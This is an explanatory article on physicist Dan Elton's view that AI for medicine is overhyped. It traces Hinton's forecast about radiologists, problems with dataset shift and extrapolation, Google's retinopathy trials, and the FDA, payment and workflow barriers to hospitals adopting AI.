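# Dan Elton on why AI has not transformed medicine and radiology

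## What did Dan Elton say about AI in medicine, and which predictions was he answering?

Dan Elton is a physicist who has researched artificial intelligence for medical imaging and writes *More is Different*, a newsletter on science and technology. On March 29, 2022, he published a post there titled "AI for medicine is overhyped right now". In it, he also asked whether the state of medical AI should change anyone's timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and timelines are estimates of when AGI, or AI that could endanger humanity, will arrive. Elton's main example was radiology, the specialty whose physicians interpret X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other medical images.

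Radiology looks unusually easy to automate because the images are digital, much of the work consists of recognizing patterns, and researchers can grade a program against known diagnoses. Most hopes of automating it rested on deep learning. Engineers feed a many-layered neural network a large number of scans with known diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its answers come close to the known ones.

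Elton earned a doctorate in physics from Stony Brook University in 2016, according to *Daniel Elton*, a profile on the site of Carboncopies, a foundation that studies how to emulate brains on computers. He said in a comment on the forum LessWrong that his subject was molecular dynamics simulation, which computes how atoms and molecules move, step by step, from the forces between them. He later became a contract staff scientist at the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. On the audio chat app Clubhouse, he listed AI safety among his interests, next to a paper of his on AI systems that explain their own outputs. So he knew hospital software firsthand and also followed the debate about dangerous AI, which is an uncommon combination. His newsletter, *More is Different*, is free and roughly monthly. The directory Reletter lists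 54 issues, with recent ones on vaccines made from yeast, Long COVID research and a fake MIT paper about AI and scientific productivity.

### Hinton's forecast of 2016

Elton set out to answer a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of deep learning. According to Data Skeptic, a podcast on machine learning, Hinton made it at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told the audience in Toronto. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do "better than radiologists" in five years' time, because a network would get far more experience than any doctor. He then said "It might be ten years", and added that there were plenty of radiologists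 already.

The economist Joshua Gans was in the room. He recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, and that neither objected. Gans found the argument compelling then, but he now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his prescription to stop training people. Hinton had real expertise on the prediction, but judging the prescription requires knowing much more than how well neural networks recognize patterns, including how much of their day radiologists spend reading scans, whether hospitals will adopt a better reader once one exists, and how many more scans doctors will order when reading gets cheaper.

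The timing of the advice had some logic. A Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that radiology residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, often lasts five or six years. A doctor who began in 2017 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected machines to outperform radiologists.

### The post of March 2022

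The blog New Savanna reprinted passages from Elton's post the next day, in *AI has yet to take over radiology* (2022), with the blogger's own comments in between. In those passages Elton did not dispute what deep learning could do in principle. He wrote that Hinton's case for automating much of radiology "remains very strong". His complaint was that little of it had happened. Medical data vary too much from place to place, there are too few of them, and human biology is complicated, and he called all of these "huge barriers". (Elton counted four and a half years since the forecast. It was more than five, so Hinton's shorter limit had already passed.)

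Much of Elton's evidence came from his own experience. He had spent three years working on AI for radiology, partly with Ronald Summers, a leading researcher in the field at the NIH Clinical Center. Outsiders he told about this work invariably believed hospitals were already using AI heavily. He wrote that AI was in fact "not yet guiding clinical decision making", and his impression was that only three or four applications had come into wide use in radiology. These did fairly simple image analysis, such as detecting hemorrhages in MRI scans. Hospitals wanted AI mainly for triage, in which software moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist.

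The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body in the United States, had published a survey of its members in April 2021. According to Radiology Today, more than 1,800 responded and 30% of radiologists were using AI in their practice, most of them for specific tasks such as finding bleeding inside the skull, blood clots in the lungs and abnormalities in mammograms. That short list fits Elton's impression that there were only three or four applications. But his broader statement that AI was "not yet guiding clinical decision making" goes too far if read literally, because 30% is a substantial minority and a program that marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram influences a clinical decision, even though a radiologist makes it.

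Two years after the post, Fortune (2024) reported a much lower estimate, that just 2% of radiology practices used AI. That figure counts practices rather than doctors. The College also found that large practices were more likely to use AI than small ones, which would make the share of radiologists using AI higher than the share of practices, though hardly by enough to explain a gap this wide.

Summers's own laboratory is an example of what Elton described. It developed programs that detect colon cancer, osteoporosis, diabetes and other conditions on scans, but none was widely adopted. Summers told Fortune that the "culture of medicine" was one reason. His explanation concerns doctors and institutions, while the barriers described in Elton's 2022 post concern data and biology.

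Elton's most serious charge was that companies concealed failures. He wrote that, as an insider, he heard "fairly often" of AI systems that performed worse in real use, and that these failures mostly stayed "under wraps" for business reasons. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because if he is right, the evidence is mostly hidden. The American College of Radiology also stated that most diagnostic algorithms for images do worse in the real world. It did so in *An Essential Roadmap for AI in Radiology*, a blog post that drew on survey figures like those above, and added that 80% of the respondents who did not use AI saw "no benefit" in it. The College represents radiologists, who have a stake in the answer. But they are also the customers, and a product has a problem if four in five non-users see no benefit in it, whatever their motives.

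None of this moved Elton's timelines. He said at the start of the post that he personally would not update them.

### Watson Health

Elton's example of a failure too large to hide was Watson Health, IBM's medical business. IBM's Watson computer system won the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and many people took the win as a sign that AI would soon transform whole industries. IBM founded Watson Health in 2015, with aims that included improving how doctors prescribe treatments for cancer and diabetes (Cordon and Kaboli, 2022, *IBM’s stalled ambitions with Watson show AI isn’t elementary*). Elton dated the launch to about ten years before his post. That is too early for the business unit but about right for IBM's wider work on health care, which had gone on for more than a decade, according to Quartz.

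IBM put billions of dollars into Watson Health and had a series of public setbacks. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. Elton gave the price as about $1 billion and wrote that IBM had sold the business "for parts", which is also how Quartz described the deal. He mentioned rumors of a new "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest in the field collapse, but none followed.

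Watson Health is good evidence for the first half of Elton's title, because a large company promised a revolution in medicine, spent heavily for years and left. It has less bearing on Hinton's forecast. IBM's best-known medical goal was to advise doctors on treatment, and failing at that does not show that AI can't recognize disease in images.

### The forecasts after ten years

Hinton's longer deadline passed in late 2026. A commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* had set the date at November 2026 and read the forecast to mean that deep learning should by then be able to replace radiologists completely, except where the law requires a trained physician. That test is stricter than Hinton's, since he had said only that the machines would do better than radiologists.

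He was partly right about accuracy. Companies such as Lunit, Aidoc and Qure.ai have released models that detect hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists on both accuracy and speed in benchmark tests, according to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 radiology models for marketing, though clearance does not show that hospitals use them or that patients benefit. Most of these models look for one finding in one type of image. The writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes at length, gives the example of a chest CT, where one model checks for lung nodules, another checks for rib fractures, and a third scores calcium in the coronary arteries. To cover even a modest part of a day's cases, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know which to use for each question. The forecast came true if "better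 than radiologists" means winning on a well-defined question, but the models Mousa described were still well short of taking whatever scan comes in and reporting everything on it that matters.

The advice to stop training radiologists looks much worse in hindsight. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and there is still a shortage. In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The medical site Medscape put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. An earlier figure that Mousa cites, $520,000, was 48% above the 2015 average. Residency programs offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

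The Mayo Clinic is the most striking single case because it uses so much AI. Its radiology department runs more than 250 AI models, and its staff of radiologists has grown from about 260 in 2016 to over 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Mayo is a rich and famous hospital system, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the country, where growth was far slower. Still, its growth is evidence against the view that radiologists have kept their jobs only because hospitals ignore AI.

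Demand for radiology has grown faster than the supply of doctors. Radiology case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research body, examined 2.9 million outpatient scans of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. It found that the wait between scan and interpretation grew by 27% from 2023 to 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over thirty years, or less than 1% a year, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, are also scarce. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than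 a labor market of its size would normally have, write O'Donnell and Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

Some students seem to have taken Hinton's advice. In 2020, graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency posts. *Premature Autopsy*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, attributes this to fear that radiology had become too risky a career. By 2024 the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. Some of the other posts in 2020 may have gone to graduates of foreign schools, and students choose specialties for many reasons. But a doctor who was in college in 2016 also recalls in The New Republic that Hinton's words were "consequential".

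In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to interpret most images. Limiting the claim to image analysis makes his forecast about accuracy easier to defend, but not his advice, because whether a country has enough radiologists depends on all the work they do.

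He went further in June 2026, calling it "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. One of the two reasons he gave was that he had based his idea of the job on a former student, a physician with a physics doctorate who did not much like people and had found a post in which he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach, and diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time, according to an estimate Gans gives.

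Hinton's other reason was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it gets cheaper. If software cuts the time it takes to read a scan by a fifth and doctors then order 25% more scans, radiologists spend the same total hours reading (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If orders rise further, hospitals need more radiologists than before. The mechanism is sound, but it is hard to say how much of the past decade it explains. Americans have also grown older and more of them have insurance, and both changes would have raised the number of scans without any AI. The longer waits in 2023 and 2024 also fit a little awkwardly with Hinton's account, in which AI was making reading faster.

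Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but this time he did not name a year. He said he did not know whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer. In April 2026, NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, was considering replacing some of its radiologists with AI, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

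## Why do models that do well in the laboratory fail in hospitals?

Two years before his post, Elton published a theory of why AI systems often do worse once hospitals install them. In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020), he argued that a deep network works by interpolation, which means predicting between known examples. It has no basis for extrapolating, or predicting beyond the range those examples cover. A scan from an unfamiliar machine may lie outside that range, so the network can get it wrong even if it did well in its developers' tests.

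### Double descent and the parabola

The argument starts from how a network's size affects its errors on new data. Statisticians used to teach that a small model misses real patterns, a somewhat larger one captures them, and one with too many adjustable numbers also fits chance patterns in its training data, so its errors on new data rise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error falls again if the model keeps growing, which they called double descent. The second fall begins roughly where the model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, and Elton placed modern deep networks beyond that point.

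Surprisingly, a model can fit all the random noise in its data and still predict well. Elton took his explanation from the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and colleagues, who hold that such a model moves smoothly between neighboring examples, which works if the examples are numerous and close together. Hasson's group illustrated this with a network fitted to noisy points along the parabola y = x². The network followed the curve where it had points but never learned the squaring rule. If the points ran from x = −3 to x = 3, someone who had spotted the rule would predict that y is 100 at x = 10, while a method that copies the nearest example would give about 9. The network's flexibility is also a strength, because it could still fit the curve if the parabola suddenly turned into a sine wave, provided it had points along the wave.

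Elton concluded that networks have "no hope of extrapolating" outside their training data. Double descent alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it also occurs in linear regression with many variables, and a linear model fits one overall trend and extends it in every direction. The word "interpolate" causes some of the confusion. Researchers who study double descent use it for a model that fits its training examples exactly, whatever the model does between or beyond them. The parabola is better evidence, but it is a single curve with one input, and a CT scan has millions of data points. Only experiments can show whether a scan from a new hospital is "outside" the training data in a way that matters.

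### The L1 vertebra

Elton's own example was L1, the top vertebra of the five in the lower back. Doctors often measure bone density there, so a program that automates the measurement must first find L1, which looks much like its neighbors. A radiologist finds it by working down the spine to T12, the last vertebra with ribs attached, and taking the next one. Elton wrote that his team's models tended to be "brittle" and guessed that they relied on cruder cues, such as a bright object in the middle of the image or just above the kidneys.

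He did not test that guess, but some results in Elton, Sandfort and colleagues' *Accurately identifying vertebral levels in large datasets* (2020) fit it. The team trained a network on CT scans in which they had outlined L1 by hand, and tested it on 40 scans from a different hospital, at the University of Wisconsin. With 44 training scans, the network found L1 in at most 70% of cases. It chose T12, one vertebra too high, in roughly 15%, and L2, one too low, in 5%. It failed altogether in around 5%, often because of implants or other abnormalities. One would expect these mistakes from a program that has learned roughly where L1 sits but does not count vertebrae.

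The researchers then tried to get the network to use the ribs by training it to outline T12 and its ribs as well. It still tended to pick a vertebra one too high, and they gave up. But their figures suggest that the idea helped. With 22 training scans, accuracy was 40% for a network that outlined only L1 and 73% for one that also outlined T12 and its ribs together. The simpler network needed twice as many scans to reach about the same accuracy.

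Accuracy rose further, to 98% (39 of 40 scans), when the training set grew to 249 scans. Adding scans took less work because an older program roughly outlined the whole spine, so a person only had to mark which vertebra was L1. Luck may explain part of the improvement, since a version trained on 215 scans reached only 77%. But none of the training scans came from the Wisconsin hospital, so the result is evidence against calling the models brittle without qualification. The change of hospital was a fairly easy test, because most of the training scans, like the test scans, were CT images taken to examine the colon.

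The team also tried a method closer to a radiologist's. It went down the spine one vertebra at a time, estimated the level of each, and chose the numbering that best fitted all the estimates. It got L1 right in 30% of cases. It was trained on fewer and different scans, so the comparison isn't fair, but imitating the human procedure was clearly not enough to make the software reliable. The human procedure also has exceptions, since about 8% of people have a stunted or missing twelfth pair of ribs.

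By 2022 Elton was attributing the difference to knowledge of anatomy. In a passage reprinted in *AI has yet to take over radiology*, he wrote that radiologists have a mental model of the body, which lets them interpret scans taken with different settings or X-rays taken from different angles. Deep learning models appeared to lack such a model.

He had already tried to work out what kind of knowledge this might be in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020). The physicist David Deutsch holds that good explanations are hard to vary. A Greek myth explained the seasons by the recurring sadness of the goddess Demeter, and a storyteller could explain any seasons at all by swapping in another god or mood. The modern explanation, based on the tilt of the Earth's axis, leaves little to adjust because geometry fixes the rest. Elton argued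 that such explanations can hold in places where nobody has looked, as Einstein's theory did when it predicted that the sun would bend starlight. Like the myth, a deep network can fit almost anything, because it has a huge number of adjustable weights. In Elton's earlier research on molecules, a system trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy.

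To make the idea measurable, Elton proposed measuring how much a trained model must change to fit new data by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one suited to that data. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so he sketched an approximation. He also wrote that certain forms of extrapolation "will always be out of reach to deep learning", but the failures he listed came from systems built by 2020, so they don't prove that every later system will have the same limits. He believed that human perception relies largely on the same brute-force fitting as deep learning, but that people can also invent explanations.

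### What changes from one hospital to the next

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as images from another scanner, hospital or mix of patients. Works in Progress's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, and mentions a pneumonia model that did substantially worse on chest X-rays from a second hospital. Some of these drops come from avoidable mistakes by developers. Others come from slight differences in imaging equipment or in how hospitals record their data, and a hospital may have to retest or retrain a tool that already works well elsewhere.

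A different mix of patients can make a program's results less reliable even if the images look exactly like the training images. In this example, which is not Elton's, a program catches 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Its developers test it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. A hospital then uses it to screen 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill. It flags 9 of those 10 but also 99 of the 990 healthy people, so a positive result is right only 9 times in 108, or about 8%. The program's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but doctors who trusted its warnings as much as they could in the test would be badly misled.

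Radiologists routinely make this adjustment, but a program that receives only the image can't. A doctor writing in The Pennsylvania Gazette recalls how a colleague read a faint smudge on a chest X-ray that might be PCP, a pneumonia that often affects people with AIDS. The colleague would call the X-ray normal if the patient was a straight man of 50 and PCP if he was a gay man of 26.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

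Elton's main medical example of a failed extrapolation was a deep learning system Google developed to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. Elton wrote that it matched human diagnosticians in the laboratory but "performed very poorly" in field trials in Thailand because of bad lighting, low resolution and images that had been stitched together. He added that a trained diagnostician would have adapted to these conditions.

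Beede, Baylor and colleagues' *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) describes a different kind of failure, based on observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics. It reports a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with few resources could produce. Google had designed the software to reject poor photographs, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which annoyed nurses who could see nothing wrong with the picture. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 people in two hours.

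So the main problem was that the system failed to give answers, rather than that it gave wrong ones. An earlier test with images from Thailand's national screening program could hardly have revealed this, because the researchers analyzed 25,326 "gradable" images (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019), which left out the bad photographs that were the system's biggest problem in practice.

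Beede explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that Google's team changed the procedure during the fieldwork. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a blurred photograph no longer meant an automatic referral.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger study of the same program, which measured the system's accuracy in use on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system gave its results on the spot, and retina specialists in the region checked every image. A separate panel of specialists supplied the correct answers. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both.

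These results appeared two years after the fieldwork report, but they don't show that Google had fixed the system, because the study ran alongside the fieldwork, from December 2018 to March 2020. The same software could be as accurate as specialists and still be a nuisance to nurses. Rejection rates in the study ranged from 8% to 39%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Better detection doesn't necessarily reduce blindness. As Yuan and Lee point out in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), that also depends on whether the local health system can treat the patients the software finds.

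Later evidence from India is more encouraging. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from the more than 600,000 that Google's system had screened there. Sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate, not healthy. Several of the researchers worked for Google, but a check on a random sample after deployment is much more relevant to hospitals than another laboratory test.

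### An AI that explains itself

Elton's remedy was a system that explains each decision and warns its user when a case is beyond its abilities. He did not build one in the 2020 paper, but he worked through an example. Two research groups had trained networks to judge whether a lung nodule was cancerous and to score its visible features, such as how round or spiky it was. Both groups presented the scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objected that neither had shown that the scores were connected to the diagnosis. A network might score a nodule as spiky but call it cancerous for an unrelated reason.

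His check uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. For two quantities X and Y it is

$$MI(X,Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$$

where p gives the probabilities and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. (The paper prints the entropy version with its signs reversed.) If X and Y are independent, the result is zero. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line.

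Elton applied it at the layer where the network splits into a branch for the diagnosis, D, and a branch for the features. If L₁ to L_N are the activations in that layer, the relatedness score of a feature A_j is

$$R(A_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}MI(L_i,D)\,MI(L_i,A_j)$$

An activation that shares 0.5 units of information with the diagnosis and 0.4 with spikiness adds 0.2 to the score for spikiness. One that shares information only with the diagnosis adds nothing.

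A low score would be a good reason to distrust an explanation, but a high score proves less than Elton hoped. If cancerous nodules tend to be spiky, activations that carry information about cancer will usually carry some about spikiness too, even if the network doesn't use spikiness to reach its diagnosis. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to alter the activations related to spikiness and see whether the diagnosis changes. Elton also suggested a useful second check, training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the features alone. If that model does worse than the full network, the network must be using something that the explanation leaves out.

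Topol writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026) that chest X-rays contain signs of diabetes and osteoporosis that software can detect but expert clinicians can't see. Elton thought explanations in standard anatomical terms would greatly increase trust, but findings like these may not have such an explanation.

He also wanted networks to output uncertainty estimates for both the decision and the explanation. One method that takes little compute is to run the same scan through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measure how much the outputs vary.

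The warning would depend on the model's applicability domain, the range of inputs on which its predictions can be trusted. Elton borrowed the idea from chemists who predict the properties of molecules. One version draws the convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around all the training data, and raises an alarm when a new case falls outside it. With two measurements per patient, this is like stretching a rubber band around dots on a sheet of paper. With thousands of measurements, almost every new case is extreme in some combination of them, so the alarm would sound nearly all the time. Elton saw part of this problem and advised compressing the data first, but that works only if the compression keeps the differences that matter.

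Google's software in Thailand already had a crude warning of this kind. It rejected photographs below a set quality, and those rejections sent patients on unnecessary trips. A warning protects patients only if someone is available to handle the rejected cases, and Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes.

### Tests on unfamiliar patients

Commercial products do well in some independent tests and badly in others, whereas they should do badly in all of them if networks really had no hope outside their training data. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven retinopathy programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the programs did no better than human graders. Results were much better in a London test of eight programs on more than 200,000 screening visits. For the most dangerous form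 of the disease, all eight had a sensitivity between 95.8% and 99.5%, compared with 96.4% for the human graders who look at the images first. Each program's results typically varied by less than 2% between ethnic groups, ages and income levels.

Among people with no visible retinopathy, the London programs' false alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. All eight programs were approved for sale in Europe, so a hospital could have bought the best or the worst. Elton's theory explains why a product may fail in a new place, but not why one product fails and another succeeds on the same patients. Developers' choices of training data and alarm threshold probably account for much of that difference. Hospitals can't use benchmarks to choose the best product, either. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that benchmarks can weed out really bad systems but can't identify good ones.

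Some of the largest tests of AI in routine care have been in breast screening. In MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, software rated the risk in each mammogram, and the rating determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. In PRAIM, a German study, radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the comparison is less reliable. In both studies, screening with AI detected more cancers than screening without it. These results are strong evidence that a network can be useful outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about whether it can extrapolate, because mammograms are highly standardized and radiologists still read them.

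A system can also give good answers on its own but fail when people use it. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* describes a randomized study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in which members of the public used language models to make medical decisions in realistic scenarios. The models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases.

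## How do regulation, payment, workflow and liability slow adoption?

In the passages of his 2022 post that appear in *AI has yet to take over radiology*, Elton blames data and biology and doesn't mention law or money. He discussed why hospitals don't buy AI in a podcast interview, Emerj's *Generative AI for Healthcare* (2024). By then he oversaw the testing and deployment of radiology AI at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. According to the written account of the interview, Emerj's *Deploying Generative AI in Healthcare*, he talked about FDA rules, the low value of single-purpose tools and the checking that hospitals must do themselves. The account doesn't attribute any comments on malpractice or insurance to him.

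### What the FDA requires

The FDA holds imaging software to a much higher standard if it issues results without a physician's review, according to Understanding AI. When a physician still reads the scan and signs the report, the software is an assistive or triage tool, and its maker only has to show that it performs as well as products already on the market. The maker of an autonomous system must show that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as one that is blurry or comes from an unusual scanner. The FDA is stricter with these systems because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

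IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, is one of the few programs allowed to work alone. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it needs two photographs of the back of the eye, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, it has to stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. These rules amount to a handwritten version of the applicability domain that Elton wanted in 2020. Such rules are much easier to write for photographs of one part of the eye than for a chest CT, so the FDA's standard favors narrow programs, which hospitals find least useful.

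The standard for assistive tools has the opposite weakness. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. In a comment on the Works in Progress article, a developer of mammography software said that a typical validation set contains about 300 cases labeled by three radiologists and excludes the cases on which they disagreed. A second opinion would be most useful in those excluded cases. The comment is anonymous, but legal scholarship contains similar complaints. Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that rules designed for catheters and leg braces miss the risks specific to huge neural networks.

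Critics fault the FDA for being too strict, mostly with autonomous software, and too lax, mostly with assistive software, so both complaints can be right. Regulation is a good explanation for why hardly any cleared tools can take over a radiologist's reading, but it does little to explain why hospitals leave so many of them unused.

The rules also delay improvements, since a company that retrains a cleared model needs permission again. Goryachev (2026) reports in *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance* that the FDA asked for public comment in August 2026 on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In its discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that the existing framework assumed that software stops changing.

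Newer products in the United States still leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a program built on a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to many tasks. But the FDA cleared the program only as a detection aid. Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software for drafting radiology reports had received the designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but is not clearance.

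Europe has gone further than the United States in allowing AI to read scans autonomously. The EU has cleared a program from Oxipit that reads chest X-rays autonomously, according to Medical Brief. In September 2026, Vara obtained certification to report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). If American rules are the main obstacle, autonomous reading should now spread much faster in Europe than in the United States.

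Elton described a way around the FDA. He told Emerj that a hospital that builds its own AI system and uses it only in-house needs no approval, because the FDA can't regulate "local practice". This is a physicist's reading of the law, not a lawyer's. He added that the hospital would then be fully responsible for checking the system, and would need skilled data scientists and possibly a new department. The Mayo Clinic developed some of its models itself, but few small hospitals could afford to. (Elton had also attacked the FDA in 2021, but *Responding to common objections to the FDA unbanning Paxlovid* (2021) was about a Covid drug.)

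### Why a hospital may earn nothing by using AI

American insurers pay mainly for the work that doctors and other staff do, so a hospital that reads a scan with AI usually collects the same fee as one that reads it without. In a random sample of ten AI radiology products, only one had a billing code, which providers use to claim payment for a particular service, and that code was valid only in combination with human work. Ten products are too few for a good estimate, since the result is compatible with a true share from under 1% to over 40%.

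A billing code can speed adoption, as the history of mammography shows. In 1998 the FDA approved early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and in 2001 Medicare began to pay for its use. Radiologists received $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used it, so a clinic that read 10,000 a year could collect an extra $70,000. By 2010 radiologists were using the software on about 74% of American mammograms.

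Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven performed 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. This small fee had apparently helped spread a product that did patients little good, so insurers have a reason to be slow to pay for its successors.

A tool that brings in no fee has to justify its cost in some other way, and Elton thought most didn't. "The value proposition for the hospitals is not very big," he told Emerj, because a program that diagnoses a single disease may not be worth buying and installing. Reiter similarly asks whether AI is a better investment than a new scanner.

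Elton's best example of a success was a billing program rather than a diagnostic one. Mass General Brigham had installed software that picks billing codes from patients' records and doctors' notes, and it had saved a lot of money and reduced the number of claims insurers refused. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) explains that hospitals can buy such software without FDA review. This suggests that hospitals adopt AI readily enough when the savings are obvious and the risk is low.

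### How much time AI saves

A diagnostic tool can pay for itself without a billing code if it lets radiologists read more scans, since each scan brings a fee. The time it could save depends on how much of their day they spend reading. A study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images, so software that halved reading time would free 18% of their day. If the software did all the reading and nobody had to check it, a department of 100 radiologists would still have work for 64.

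That 36% is probably too low for most purposes. Readers of Works in Progress pointed out that the study counted meals and personal time as part of the working day and included teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do. Some radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. For someone who spends 80% of the day reading, halving the reading time would free 40% of the day. The study is good evidence that radiologists have other duties, but it isn't good evidence that automating their reading would make little difference.

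A bigger problem is that radiologists who use assistive software still have to read each scan. Knowable Magazine quotes the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz on a hypothetical program that finds 95% of the nodules in a lung, where radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss only one nodule in 200 (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). But the radiologist would have to search each scan as carefully as before to reach that accuracy, so the program would save no time. Searching less carefully would save time but lose some of the extra accuracy.

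People are also bad at supervising software that is usually right. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without them found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because many doctors took the lack of a prompt to mean that the film was clear. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that hospitals should track how often radiologists agree with a program, and that someone should talk to those who accept 99% of its results when it is right 95% of the time.

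Checking has also limited the time AI saves in office work. Reiter reports that a medical scribe, a program that writes up a doctor's consultations, cut report-writing time by 9% in 2022. The best scribe in a 2025 study cut it by 9.5%, although language models had improved enormously in between. Reiter suggests that better models may save little extra time as long as doctors must check every report. If a doctor spends 10% of the day on reports, a 9% saving frees about 1% of the day.

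Even accurate software can disrupt a radiologist's work. Leonardo Kayat Bittencourt, a radiologist in Cleveland, says in Imalogix's *Rethink Imaging* that he would choose an 80% accurate tool that fits his workflow over a perfect one that takes radiologists out of their usual reading software. Usefulness also depends on the disease. The mammography developer saw little point in triage, because a radiologist with 50 cases to finish today will read them all anyway. An hour's delay can matter a great deal for a brain hemorrhage, which probably explains why Elton saw many hospitals using triage for that condition.

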